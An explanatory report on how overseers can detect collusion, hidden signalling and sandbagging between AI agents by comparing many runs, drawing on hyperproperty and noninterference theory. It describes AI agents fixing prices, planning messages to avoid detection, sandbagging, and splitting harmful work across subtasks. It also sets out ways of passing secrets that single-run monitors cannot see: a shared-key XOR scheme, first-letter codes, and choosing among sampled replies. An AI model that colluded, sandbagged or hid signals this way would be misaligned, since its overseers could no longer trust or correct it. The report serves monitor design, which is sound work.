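# Detecting Collusion Between AI Agents by Comparing Many Runs

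## Agents, runs and monitors

Collusion between AI agents is cooperation that the people responsible for the agents did not intend and would forbid. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, describes it as undesired cooperation and warns that agents working together could get around safeguards or laws. Researchers have staged it in simulated markets, voting committees and code reviews. Collusion is hard to detect because colluding agents may leave a record that honest agents could also have left, in which case even a careful reading of the record cannot show whether they colluded.

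### Agents and their traces

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this software "scaffolding". It gives the model tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it pursue a goal that a user has stated in ordinary language. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a tool call, which is a request such as opening a web page or running a program. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step.

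A run is one execution of a whole system from start to finish, whether it has one agent or several. The trace is the record of that run that an overseer can read, and a trajectory is the part of the trace that belongs to one agent. If five agents draft a contract together, that makes one run, one trace and five trajectories.

Traces usually contain the agents' messages, their tool calls and the results of those calls. Some also contain written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer or act. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) assembled the traces of 10,919 runs on software and research tasks, and 4,426 of them include reasoning. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also record its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it writes each word.

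An overseer's trace can leave out much of what happened. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulate a committee of agents and give their monitor each member's public messages and activations, but not the members' instructions or the private channel that the colluding members share.

### How monitors read traces today

A monitor is a person, a program or a model that reads traces and decides whether to raise an alarm. At AI companies the first reader is usually a model. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how this works. A separate model reads the trace after the agent has acted, too late to stop the action, and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a concern and decide what to do.

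The instructions for such a monitor can be short. In an example from *Telling FIBS* (2026), the monitor receives the user's task and the agent's messages, tool calls and results so far. It must look for actions that go beyond the task or against the user's wishes, such as unrequested payments or weakened protections, and give a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often run cheap monitors over most activity and keep the strong ones for riskier work, because reading everything with the best monitor is expensive. It also describes a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, in which METR found that the monitors entirely missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of its task. This gap matters for detecting collusion because subagent calls are one way that agents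 work together.

Monitors catch more bad behaviour when they can read an agent's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which this access raised the average share caught from 52% to 80%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also states that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs.

The monitor in all these examples is a single-run monitor, meaning that its verdict depends on only one trace. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) defines the class as any function of one trace, at any level of capability. A more capable model may get more out of the trace, but it still has no information from other runs.

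### Covert coordination, hidden signalling and sandbagging

Two roofers bidding for work on the same school agree over lunch that one of them will bid high. Neither bid reveals the agreement on its own. This is covert coordination, in which the parties act on a common plan and conceal that they have one. Two AI agents that set prices for rival shops could likewise secretly agree to keep both prices high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests looking for covert coordination in outcomes and in communication. Outcomes include prices, bids and the use of resources, where a suspiciously stable pattern may appear. Communication includes what agents put into tool calls and write to memory. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms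 can raise prices, so a high price doesn't necessarily indicate a secret agreement.

A bridge player who touches an ear to tell a partner about the cards is using hidden signalling. The gesture is a covert channel, which is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. Hiding information in a message that looks ordinary is called steganography. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "secret collusion" to agents' use of steganography to conceal from oversight what their interactions are really about. In a simulated market described in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026), one seller uses the first letter of its messages to tell the other whether to keep or lower its price, and the messages look normal to anyone else who reads them.

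Agents can also coordinate without signalling. In another version of the same market, a joint reward produces the collusion and the messages are neutral. Denamganaï says that a test for the code will not find this kind of collusion.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. An AI model might hide a dangerous ability so that its developer will release the model without restrictions. It might also hold back on work that safety depends on, for example by leaving a flaw it found out of a security review. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates these two forms and focuses on the second.

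Sandbagging is not always collusion, because one agent can do it alone. It belongs with the other two because it poses the same difficulty for a reader. A wrong answer from a model that could not do better may match, word for word, a wrong answer from a model that chose not to. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is measured against the model's capability, which the overseer may not know. In one suspicious trace from METR's collection, an agent gave up on a machine-learning task and blamed computational limits after using 50.2% of its allowance of text, although other models and humans had shown the task to be feasible. METR warns that models may do such things for entirely benign reasons. A model that has run out of ideas also stops early.

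### Why developers and regulators want to know

Developers now give agents a growing share of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. According to GovAI, companies monitor their agents because a model with aims of its own could use this access to sabotage the research meant to expose it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was based on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make such deployments very robust, though METR expected that to change within months.

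Developers also rely on tests to decide which models they can safely release. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If developers cannot rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, they cannot tell how far to trust a reassuring score.

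Competition regulators have a narrower interest in secret price agreements, which harm buyers whether people or programs make them. On 4 March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published a post on how algorithms and AI systems may facilitate collusion, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) reports that the authority describes four categories of this risk and that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Fines that large also make a false accusation expensive.

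### Three meanings of "many runs"

The first question is when an honest system could have produced the same trace as a colluding or sandbagging one, so that no reader of that trace could tell them apart. The second is what an overseer can learn in those cases by comparing traces, and what resources that takes. Computer scientists use the term "hyperproperties" for properties that belong to a set of traces and may not show in any single one. Comparing many runs can mean three different things, and the answer to the second question is different for each.

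People sometimes use "many runs" to mean the trajectories of several agents within one run. Strictly this is a single run, but a monitor that reads each agent separately treats it as several. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, three to eight agents argue for four rounds and then vote between two options, and some may have private instructions to push the worse one. The pattern across members can look suspicious even when each message looks fine. Mohsin and Rahman also cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues (2026), who split an attack across several model instances. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. Joining the trajectories requires no new run, only good records of which agents worked together. But its value is limited, because an overseer who has joined them all is still reading the trace of a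 single run.

A second meaning is replay, which runs one system again with an input changed. Replay is an experiment, whereas the other two methods only observe. Denamganaï takes an agent's logged prompt, rewords the message in it while keeping the meaning, and checks whether the agent now acts differently. An agent that is reading a code in the wording should act differently, while an uninvolved agent put in its place should not. Replay can also test for sandbagging. *Propensities Please* gives a model a harmless test, once plainly and once with a note presenting it as a test for dangerous capabilities, and looks for a drop in performance. Replay is based on noninterference, the requirement that changing a secret leaves everything a given observer can see unchanged. It requires far more access than reading logs does. A developer can usually re-run its own agents, but a regulator with only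 a company's logs cannot.

The last meaning is an archive of runs that should be unrelated, with different users, days and tasks. Any link between them is suspicious. In September 2026, for instance, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left for each other on a public wiki. An overseer can search an archive without re-running anything, but needs the records of many runs in one place and some idea of what a link would look like. A monitor that reads the same records one at a time doesn't compare them, even though it has the data to do so.

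### Measuring a monitor

The following example illustrates four measures that recur in the experiments. Suppose a monitor gives the traces of seven runs suspicion scores from 0 to 100. The two collusive runs score 80 and 40, and the five honest runs score 60, 30, 20, 10 and 5. The monitor raises an alarm at 50 or above, so it flags one collusive run and one honest run.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
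|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also "recall") | Share of collusive runs that raise an alarm | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| False alarm rate | Share of honest runs that raise an alarm | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the detection rate and the share of honest runs passed | (50% + 80%) / 2 = 65% |
| AUC (also "AUROC") | Chance that a random collusive run scores above a random honest one | 9 of 10 pairs, or 0.90 |

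Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy can make a poor monitor look good when most runs are honest. A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify five of these seven traces correctly, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the example, AUC is much higher than balanced accuracy because the monitor ranks the runs well but the threshold is badly placed. A threshold of 35 would catch both collusive runs with no additional false alarms, giving a balanced accuracy of 90%.

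A monitor with a high AUC can still flag more runs than reviewers can check. The best monitors that METR tried on its collection reached an AUC of 0.91 for sandbagging and 0.96 for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). They caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false alarm rate of 5%. METR does not rely on these figures, because many of the bad runs came from models it had told to misbehave, often in obvious ways. Some sandbagging also probably leaves nothing in a trace to detect.

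False alarms are a bigger problem when collusion is rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 are collusive, a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate produces 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Mohsin and Rahman mostly report detection at a stricter threshold, where at most 1% of honest runs raise an alarm. That threshold would still send the traces of up to 999 honest runs to the reviewers.

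## Properties of one run and properties of sets of runs

A monitor can check some rules by reading one run at a time. For example, if an agent must not write to the network after reading from a file, any run that breaks the rule contains the read and, later, the write. Checking that one bidder's secret does not affect another bidder's price requires comparing runs. The price depends on the secret only if a different secret would have led to a different price, and a single run contains only one secret and one price.

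### Trace properties and hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines this difference mathematically. It represents a run as a trace, which is the sequence of states the system passes through, and a system as the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property is a set P of allowed traces. A system satisfies the property if every one of its traces is in P (T ⊆ P), so a single trace outside P shows that the system violates the property.

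A hyperproperty is a set H of allowed sets of traces. The system satisfies it if T ∈ H, meaning that T as a whole is one of the allowed sets. Whether a trace is acceptable can therefore depend on what else the system can do. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of response times. A requirement that the mean response time in each run be under one second is a trace property, and a run that averages three seconds violates it. The requirement becomes a hyperproperty if the mean is taken over all runs. If the slow run is one of ten equally long runs and the other nine average half a second, the overall mean is 0.75 seconds and the system passes.

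If a developer removes some of a system's possible behaviours, every trace property that held before still holds, because the remaining traces were all in P already. A hyperproperty can fail, because it concerns the whole set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system obeys the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If every behaviour except outputting the secret is removed, the system breaks the rule, even though the original system could already do everything the new one does.

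### Witness sets and k-safety

A safety property forbids some bad event, such as a network write after a file read. The event must show up in finite time, and nothing later can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea by letting the bad event be a finite set of traces, each possibly cut short. They imagine an observer who can reset the system at any moment and watch it start again. If the observer collects traces that together prove a violation, those traces form a witness set. Any system that can produce all of them breaks the rule, whatever else it does.

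A rule is a k-safety hyperproperty if every system that breaks it has a witness set of at most k traces. An ordinary safety property is the case k = 1. For an example with k = 3, suppose an administrator splits a password into three shares, all of which are needed to recover it, and a system must never output all three, even in different runs. If an agent outputs one share on Monday, another on Tuesday and the last on Wednesday, the three traces together break the rule, but no two of them do. If the rule covers passwords with any number of shares, no fixed k is enough, although each violation still has a finite witness set.

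An overseer needs k traces to prove a violation of a k-safety hyperproperty. Xu classes several things that AI monitors look for as 2-safety hyperproperties, including leaks between users of a shared system. Any single trace could have come from a system that obeys the rule or from one that breaks it, so a single-run monitor cannot prove a violation. It can still have good evidence of one if the trace is much more likely under a system that breaks the rule than under one that obeys it. Xu warns against confusing proof with evidence.

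### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) contains the best-known rule about pairs of runs, which predates the word "hyperproperty". The paper models a computer as a machine that takes commands from its users one at a time and shows each user an output. To test whether a group of users G influences another user, it compares two runs from the same starting point. The first executes a sequence of commands, and the second executes the same sequence with G's commands deleted. G does not interfere with the other user if, for every possible sequence, that user sees the same output at the end of both runs.

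In one of their examples, a user must stay unaffected by all commands that create, change or delete a file. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always report to that user that there is no such file, even after someone else has created it.

Goguen and Meseguer's policies can apply to particular commands as well as particular users. Policies for AI agents need this flexibility because agents that work together are supposed to influence each other, so a ban on all influence would forbid teamwork as well as collusion. An overseer might allow a buying agent to react to another agent's announcements but not to anything that other agent read in a confidential file.

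Later authors usually state noninterference as a comparison of two runs. *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) uses a version in which any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. Suppose a pricing agent sees strong demand in two runs. Its partner's confidential cost is £3 in the first run and £5 in the second, and the agent sets a price of £10 in the first and £12 in the second. If nothing else varies between the runs, these two traces are a witness set, which proves that the confidential cost influenced the price.

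*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a real leak of this kind on EDAS, a website for managing academic conferences. The site showed each author a table of submitted papers, and a separate run of the program produced each row. At a conference that had already announced its decisions, the accepted paper had "not yet assigned" in the session column and the rejected paper had a blank. Two papers at another conference were officially still pending, but one had "not yet assigned" in that column and the other had a blank. An author who compared the rows could tell that the chair had accepted the first pending paper and rejected the second. Someone who saw only one pending row would have had no reason to read anything into the column. EDAS fixed the fault after Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner reported it.

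Software that follows secrets through a single run can miss a leak for the same reason. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example from CaMeL, a system that protects agents by labelling data as secret or public and blocking secret data from leaving. An attacker's program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the balance is high, "rich" stays true and keeps its public label, so CaMeL lets the agent email the answer to the attacker. Detecting that "rich" depends on the balance requires considering what would have happened with a low balance.

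### Systems that use chance

Language models usually pick their words at random from a range of likely ones, so an agent can respond to the same prompt in different ways. Honest systems therefore fail the two-run form of noninterference, because two runs with the same public inputs may end differently by chance, with no secret involved.

In *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, Macedo and Pacheco (2025) show the problem with a model of a conference where one reviewer must learn nothing about articles assigned only to others. They try three kinds of editor. An editor who always follows the most favourable review of an article satisfies noninterference. An editor who follows any one of the article's reviews, chosen arbitrarily, violates it. In the counterexample that their software found, the reviews were "accept" and "major revision" in both runs, but the editor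 followed a different one in each. This editor used no secret information, unlike the third kind, who also draws on reviews of other articles, perhaps to keep to a quota.

Generalized noninterference distinguishes the arbitrary editor from the one with a quota. It requires that for any two runs X and Y of a system, the system can also produce a run Z with the secret inputs of X and the public inputs and outputs of Y. Everything an outsider can see must therefore be compatible with every possible secret. The arbitrary editor meets this requirement. The editor with a quota, who consults other articles, does not, because some decisions on the reviewer's articles are possible only if the secret reviews contain certain recommendations.

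Generalized noninterference is weak because it depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. For example, the earlier system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit could output the secret in 98% of runs, a fixed 0 in 1% and a fixed 1 in 1%. Both outputs would still be possible with either secret, so the system would satisfy generalized noninterference. But anyone who guessed that the output equals the secret would be right 99% of the time.

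For AI agents, the rule therefore has to require that every public output is equally likely whatever the secret is. Garby and colleagues adopt this version, called probabilistic noninterference, because language models are random. They designed LLMBDA, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and gave a computer-checked proof that all its programs satisfy the rule, including agents that write and run their own code. The guarantee does not cover what an observer may learn from whether a program finishes.

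An overseer who has only observed runs cannot get such certainty. Xu shows that if the same outputs can occur under either secret, no finite number of runs proves that their probabilities differ between the two secrets. Equality of probabilities is therefore not a k-safety property for any k. The overseer has to estimate the difference statistically, and smaller differences require more runs.

### Self-composition

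A rule about a fixed number of runs can be turned into a rule about one run. In *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) do this for noninterference by joining a program to a copy of itself and treating the two as a single larger program.

For example, a program might set a price by adding £2 to a public cost, and another £1 if a secret reserve price is above £100. We can join this program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed, so that the two cannot affect each other. Both copies start with the same cost, but their reserves may differ. The original program obeys noninterference if the two prices are always equal at the end. With a cost of £10 and reserves of £90 and £110, the prices are £12 and £13. This one run of the combined program proves that the original leaks information about the reserve, which no single run of the original could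 show.

Clarkson and Schneider extended this to every k-safety hyperproperty. For any such rule, they show how to construct an ordinary safety property that holds for k copies of the system running side by side exactly when the rule holds for the original. Programmers can then check the rule with existing tools for single runs. However, the number of joint states can grow exponentially with k. If a system has 1,000 states, two copies have up to a million joint states and three have up to a billion. The method also does not cover generalized noninterference, which requires that some further run exist. A fixed number of copies can reveal a forbidden combination of runs, but it cannot show that a required run is missing.

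Overseers can use the same idea without analysing any code. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses secure multi-execution, in which several copies of a system run in parallel with different secret inputs. A monitor that receives all the traces as a single record can directly compare how the system behaved with each secret. Like replay, this method is unavailable to an overseer who has only logs.

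### What a monitor can conclude from observed runs

Many overseers see runs as they happen, or find them in a log, and have no model of the system that produced them. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the rule uses "for all runs" or "there exists a run".

*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) starts with the rule that an event must occur at the same steps in all runs. Suppose the event occurs at steps 1 and 4 in one run, and at steps 1, 2 and 5 in another. The runs disagree at steps 2, 4 and 5. No later run can change that, so the monitor has proved a violation. It can never prove compliance, because the next run might disagree with all the earlier ones. Finkbeiner and colleagues proved that monitoring can never confirm a "for all" rule, unless nothing could break the rule. Noninterference in its two-run form is a "for all" rule that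 can be broken, so a million runs without a violation do not confirm it.

A rule could instead require every run to have some other run that agrees with it. The monitor can never report a violation of this rule, because the next run may match one that has no match yet. It can never report compliance either, because the next run may itself have no match. Stucki and colleagues proved that this happens with a large class of "for every run there exists another" rules, in which a run cannot always serve as its own match and each moment of a run could, in principle, have a matching moment in another. Generalized noninterference has the same structure, since it requires a third run for every two.

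One solution is to limit the number of runs in advance. Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that a monitor can then decide even these rules, at the latest when it reaches the limit. An overseer with a closed archive of logs can do this, but the verdict applies only to the archive. If the archive has no matching run, the system may be unable to produce one, or nobody may have recorded one.

The other way around this problem is to use a model of the system. Stucki and colleagues combine observed runs with an analysis of the program's code, which can establish that no matching run exists. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the monitor a "generator", a function that constructs the runs to search. One of its examples is the rule that every run must look, to the public, like some run that began in a non-secret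 state. Such a run might never be observed, so the monitor generates all runs that might begin in a non-secret state and checks whether any of them looks the same to the public as the observed run. If none does, this proves a violation.

This proof is sound only if the generator includes every run the system could produce. It may also include runs the system could not produce, but each extra run is another potential match and makes violations harder to find. This is a serious obstacle with language models, because a model that samples its words gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of texts. A generator that included them all would almost always contain a match, so the monitor would hardly ever raise an alarm. The method therefore suits conventional software, whose code limits what it can do, better than it suits agents.

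### The work of checking a log

Even when a verdict is possible, a monitor that compares pairs of runs may have to keep every trace, because a future run could conflict with any of them. A monitor that checks each run separately can discard the trace once it has read it.

How much the monitor must store depends on the rule. Finkbeiner and colleagues contrast two cases. If all runs must have the same output, the monitor can store the first trace and compare every later one with it. If runs must have the same output only when their inputs agree, the monitor must store an output for each input it has seen. Noninterference is a rule of this second kind, which requires more storage. They also found two ways to reduce the work that often apply in practice. The monitor can skip half the comparisons if a comparison gives the same result in either direction, and it can drop a trace when another trace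 constrains future runs more strictly.

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner worked out how the difficulty grows with the size of the record. Their results depend on how the record stores the runs.

| How the record stores runs | Noninterference | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| As a tree, merging runs with the same beginning | L-complete | L-complete |
| As a graph without loops, merging the same beginnings and endings | NL-complete | coNP-complete |
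| As a graph with loops, such as a full model of the system | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |

These labels are standard classes of difficulty. "L" means that the monitor needs very little working memory beyond the record itself, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the record's size. Problems in NL can be solved in time that grows as a fixed power of the size. No known method guarantees this for coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems. The difficulty jumps because a small graph can represent an enormous number of runs. Thirty successive choices between two options need only about sixty states but produce more than a billion runs. A tree needs a separate endpoint for each run, so a small tree cannot represent as many. For full models, Finkbeiner (2025) reports in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that each additional switch between "for all" and "there exists" in a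 rule adds another exponential increase in the computing resources needed.

The entries for trees are encouraging, since developers very often store logs as trees or can convert them to trees. But a check that needs little memory can still take a long time. METR's collection of 10,919 runs contains about 60 million pairs, and a simple search for the third run that generalized noninterference requires could involve 1.3 trillion combinations. At that scale, it is feasible to compare short fields exactly, but not to have a language model read every pair of traces.

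Finkbeiner and colleagues also studied how hard it is to tell in advance whether monitoring a rule could ever produce a verdict. For "for all" rules over an unlimited number of runs, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which is no harder than for rules about single runs.

### Two agents with a shared key

All these methods assume that the traces contain the information the rule is about. A small example shows what happens when they do not.

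Agent A learns a secret bit h, such as whether a confidential safety test went well. The bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent A then sends agent B a remark r, which might end with "Thanks" if h is 0 and "Regards" if h is 1. Agent B then takes an action a, such as choosing between two equally good suppliers. The overseer's trace contains r and a but not h.

In the honest system, r and a are independent tosses of a fair coin. Each of the four possible pairs (r, a) has probability 1/4, whatever the value of h.

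In each run of the colluding system, A and B share a fresh random key bit k that the overseer doesn't know. They combine bits with XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Agent A sends r = h XOR k, and agent B takes the action a = r XOR k. Applying the same key twice cancels it out, so a = (h XOR k) XOR k = h, and B's action matches the secret in every run. This scheme is a one-time pad.

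| Secret h | Key k | Remark r = h XOR k | Action a = r XOR k | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Each pair (r, a) appears in exactly one row, so each has probability 1/4, just as in the honest system. One trace therefore gives no information about which system produced it. If every run has a new secret and a new key, more traces do not help, however capable the monitor is, because any particular record of n runs has probability (1/4)^n under both systems. Hyperproperties do not help either. The two systems produce the same set of (r, a) traces with the same probabilities, so any rule about those traces holds for both or for neither.

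If the trace also includes the secret h, an observer sees a = h in every run of the colluding system. An honest pair matches the secret in any one run with probability 1/2, so an alarm that flags a single run whenever a = h catches every collusive run but also flags half of the honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Repeated runs make detection more reliable, because an honest pair matches the secret in all n runs with probability only 1/2^n, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten runs and about 1 in a million for twenty.

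The probability 1/2^n shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, as the theory of monitoring predicts. The colluding system violates generalized noninterference because it can never produce a run with h = 0 and a = 1. An observer can notice that no such run has appeared but, without a model of the agents, cannot rule out that the next run will be one. An overseer who could re-run the system with the same random draws and only the secret h changed would need two runs, because the colluders' action would change with h and the honest agent's would not.

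The disguise is perfect only under two demanding conditions. First, the agents need a new shared key bit for every secret bit they pass on. If they reuse one key, r XOR a equals that key in every run. An honest pair would produce the same value in all n runs with probability only 1/2^(n−1), so an overseer could catch the colluding pair from r and a alone. Second, honest behaviour has to look like fair coin tosses. If honest agents end 90% of their remarks with "Thanks", a pair that does so only half the time will stand out after enough runs, even to an overseer who never learns h.

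## Which kinds of collusion cannot be seen in one run

Two agents that share a fresh secret key can collude in every run and still leave only traces that an honest pair could have left. A short argument extends this point to collusion in general:

1. A single-run monitor's verdict depends on one trace.
2. Some honest system could have produced the same trace.
3. Therefore the trace does not prove collusion.

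A monitor that flags a certain trace will flag it regardless of which system produced it. If an honest system can produce the same trace as a colluding one, the monitor will sometimes raise false alarms. It can avoid them only by ignoring that trace, which means it will also miss the colluders who produce it.

The first premise is true by definition, even for a monitor trained on thousands of past runs, as long as it judges each new trace separately.

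Whether one run can prove collusion depends on whether an honest system could have left the same trace. For noninterference, such a system always exists, as Xu notes, but it may be one that nobody would build. Overseers usually know something about their agents, such as which model they run on and what instructions they received, and this rules out many systems. A trace proves collusion if none of the remaining honest systems could have produced it. This also depends on what the trace records and what the rules forbid.

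### A formal account of secret collusion

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and call it secret if the agents hide it with steganography.

In the model, every possible group of agents has its own channel, and a message on that channel reaches everyone in the group. The weakest monitor only reads the channels. A stronger one also reads each agent's internal state and can simulate the agent from that state. An active monitor can insert messages. The argument about single traces applies only to monitors that do nothing but read, because simulating an agent, or inserting a message to see how it reacts, creates new behaviour to compare with the old.

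The model also explains why agents might hide their collusion. An agent's objective J is the sum of a main goal g, such as the return on a portfolio, and a term h for side conditions, such as not committing fraud. Collusion raises g by the same amount whether it is open or secret. Open collusion lowers h because the overseer punishes it, but secret collusion leaves h where it would be if the agents were honest. The figures below are invented examples.

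| Behaviour | Goal g | Conditions h | Total J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Open collusion | 15 | −8 | 7 |
| Secret collusion | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Motwani and colleagues derive the same ranking, with secret collusion first, honesty second and open collusion last. Honesty ranks above open collusion only if the penalty is larger than the gain, an assumption they do not state. With a penalty of 3, open collusion would earn 12, more than honesty. Secret collusion earns the most in either case. The agents need not intend to deceive, because training toward a badly specified objective could be enough to produce this behaviour.

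This model assumes that colluders look like honest agents, meaning that h is the same for both. This is guaranteed only if secret colluders and honest agents leave the same traces equally often. Motwani and colleagues note that a monitor with a precise description of ordinary messages can detect steganography that distorts them. It cannot detect perfectly secure steganography, because that leaves the distribution of messages unchanged.

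### Five ways to collude

Secret collusion in this sense requires a hidden channel, but agents can also collude without one. The answer to the question about honest look-alikes varies across the five ways of colluding in the table.

| How the agents collude | Could an honest system leave the same trace? | Where the violation shows |
|---|---|---|
| They agree in plain words | No, if the rules forbid such agreements | One trajectory for an offer, the whole trace for an agreement |
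| They use a secret code | Yes | A set of runs |
| Their incentives align, without messages | Yes, unless the overseer has a reliable baseline | A set of runs, or one trace plus the baseline |
| They split harmful work into harmless-looking pieces | No, if the trace contains all the pieces | The whole trace, or a set of runs if the pieces are spread out |
| They send true messages and signal by selection | Yes | A set of runs |

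Collusion in plain words can be visible in one run. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market in which AI sellers could message each other. One seller wrote, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now" (an ask is the price a seller demands). If the rules forbid sellers to discuss prices, this message is enough to prove a violation. The offer appears in that seller's trajectory, but proving that other sellers accepted it requires their trajectories too. Mohsin and Rahman similarly distinguish attempted collusion from successful collusion, in which every colluder votes for the target option.

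Detecting collusion in the same market depends heavily on what the trace includes. In sessions with an overseer, the sellers knew it was reading their messages. One planned to appear open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing", then wished the others luck and asked whether anyone was seeing strong buyer interest. A seller with no such plan could have sent the same message. The plan is much harder to explain innocently, but only an overseer who records the agents' reasoning would see it. When the overseer found clear collusion, the simulation cut all messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent "wait" or a downward arrow, which are much closer to a code than to plain words.

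*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that, unlike the one-time pad, needs no key. One agent reads the record of an incident and tells another agent which of 16 routes to send the incident down. The record also contains a private bit that isn't needed for routing, such as whether a patient has a certain diagnosis. An honest sender sends the route and a random bit, which could be a choice between two equivalent phrasings. A leaking sender replaces the random bit with the private one.

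If the private bit is equally often 0 and 1 on every route, the two senders' messages have the same distribution. Both senders route every incident correctly, so even a monitor that knows the right routes cannot distinguish them. But anyone who knows the convention can read the private bit from the messages of the sender that uses it. The monitor has no trusted record of the private bit behind each message. Even with that record, one run would prove nothing, as in the shared-key example, because the violation is in how the message changes with the bit across runs.

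**Aligned incentives.** Agents can coordinate without exchanging any signal, as the sellers with a joint reward did in Denamganaï's market. If the trace includes the agents' instructions, an overseer can see the joint reward in a single run. Otherwise, the overseer can detect the coordination only from its outcome. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that outcome-based tests work well when coordination visibly distorts results, but less well when agents pass on a little information and leave results mostly intact.

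A monitor that reads one message at a time can miss a harmful project split across several messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where one message achieves a harmful aim by itself, from harm that exists only in a combination of messages. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks of the second kind, divided into six subtasks on average. Three guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe, were used to check that the subtasks looked harmless without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks.

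An overseer who puts the pieces together can see the harm. If the rules forbid the finished product, there can be no honest look-alike, because a system that follows the rules would not have completed it. When the pieces are in different runs, the overseer needs a trace of each one to prove the harm, as with the three password shares. This proof does not always show collusion, because in both benchmarks an attacker splits up the work, and an agent that completes a piece may know nothing about the rest. To prove collusion, the overseer also needs evidence that the agents agreed to divide the work.

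**Selected truths.** A group of agents can mislead a reader without making any false statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies feeds of accurate posts that coordinated producers choose and arrange to make a reader accept a particular claim. It distinguishes whether each post is true, what the posts jointly support, and what the reader accepts. A monitor with the whole trace can check all three, and may find that every post is true but that together they do not establish the claim. Honest enthusiasts also post one-sided truths, so this finding does not prove that anyone planned the selection.

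An agent can also signal to a partner by choosing which reply to send. In an experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the sender draws up to 16 ordinary replies from a language model and sends the first one that a public rule translates into the private bit. If half of the ordinary replies translate into each value, the chance that none of the 16 matches the bit is 1 in 65,536. In the test, the receiver could recover the bit in all 8,192 rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.6%, against 98.9% for the honest sender. The honest sender could have written any of these replies, so no single reply proves collusion. Rewording messages before delivery does not reliably prevent hidden signals. Motwani and colleagues point out that agents can signal through what they choose to mention, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

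### Why a collusive price needs a baseline

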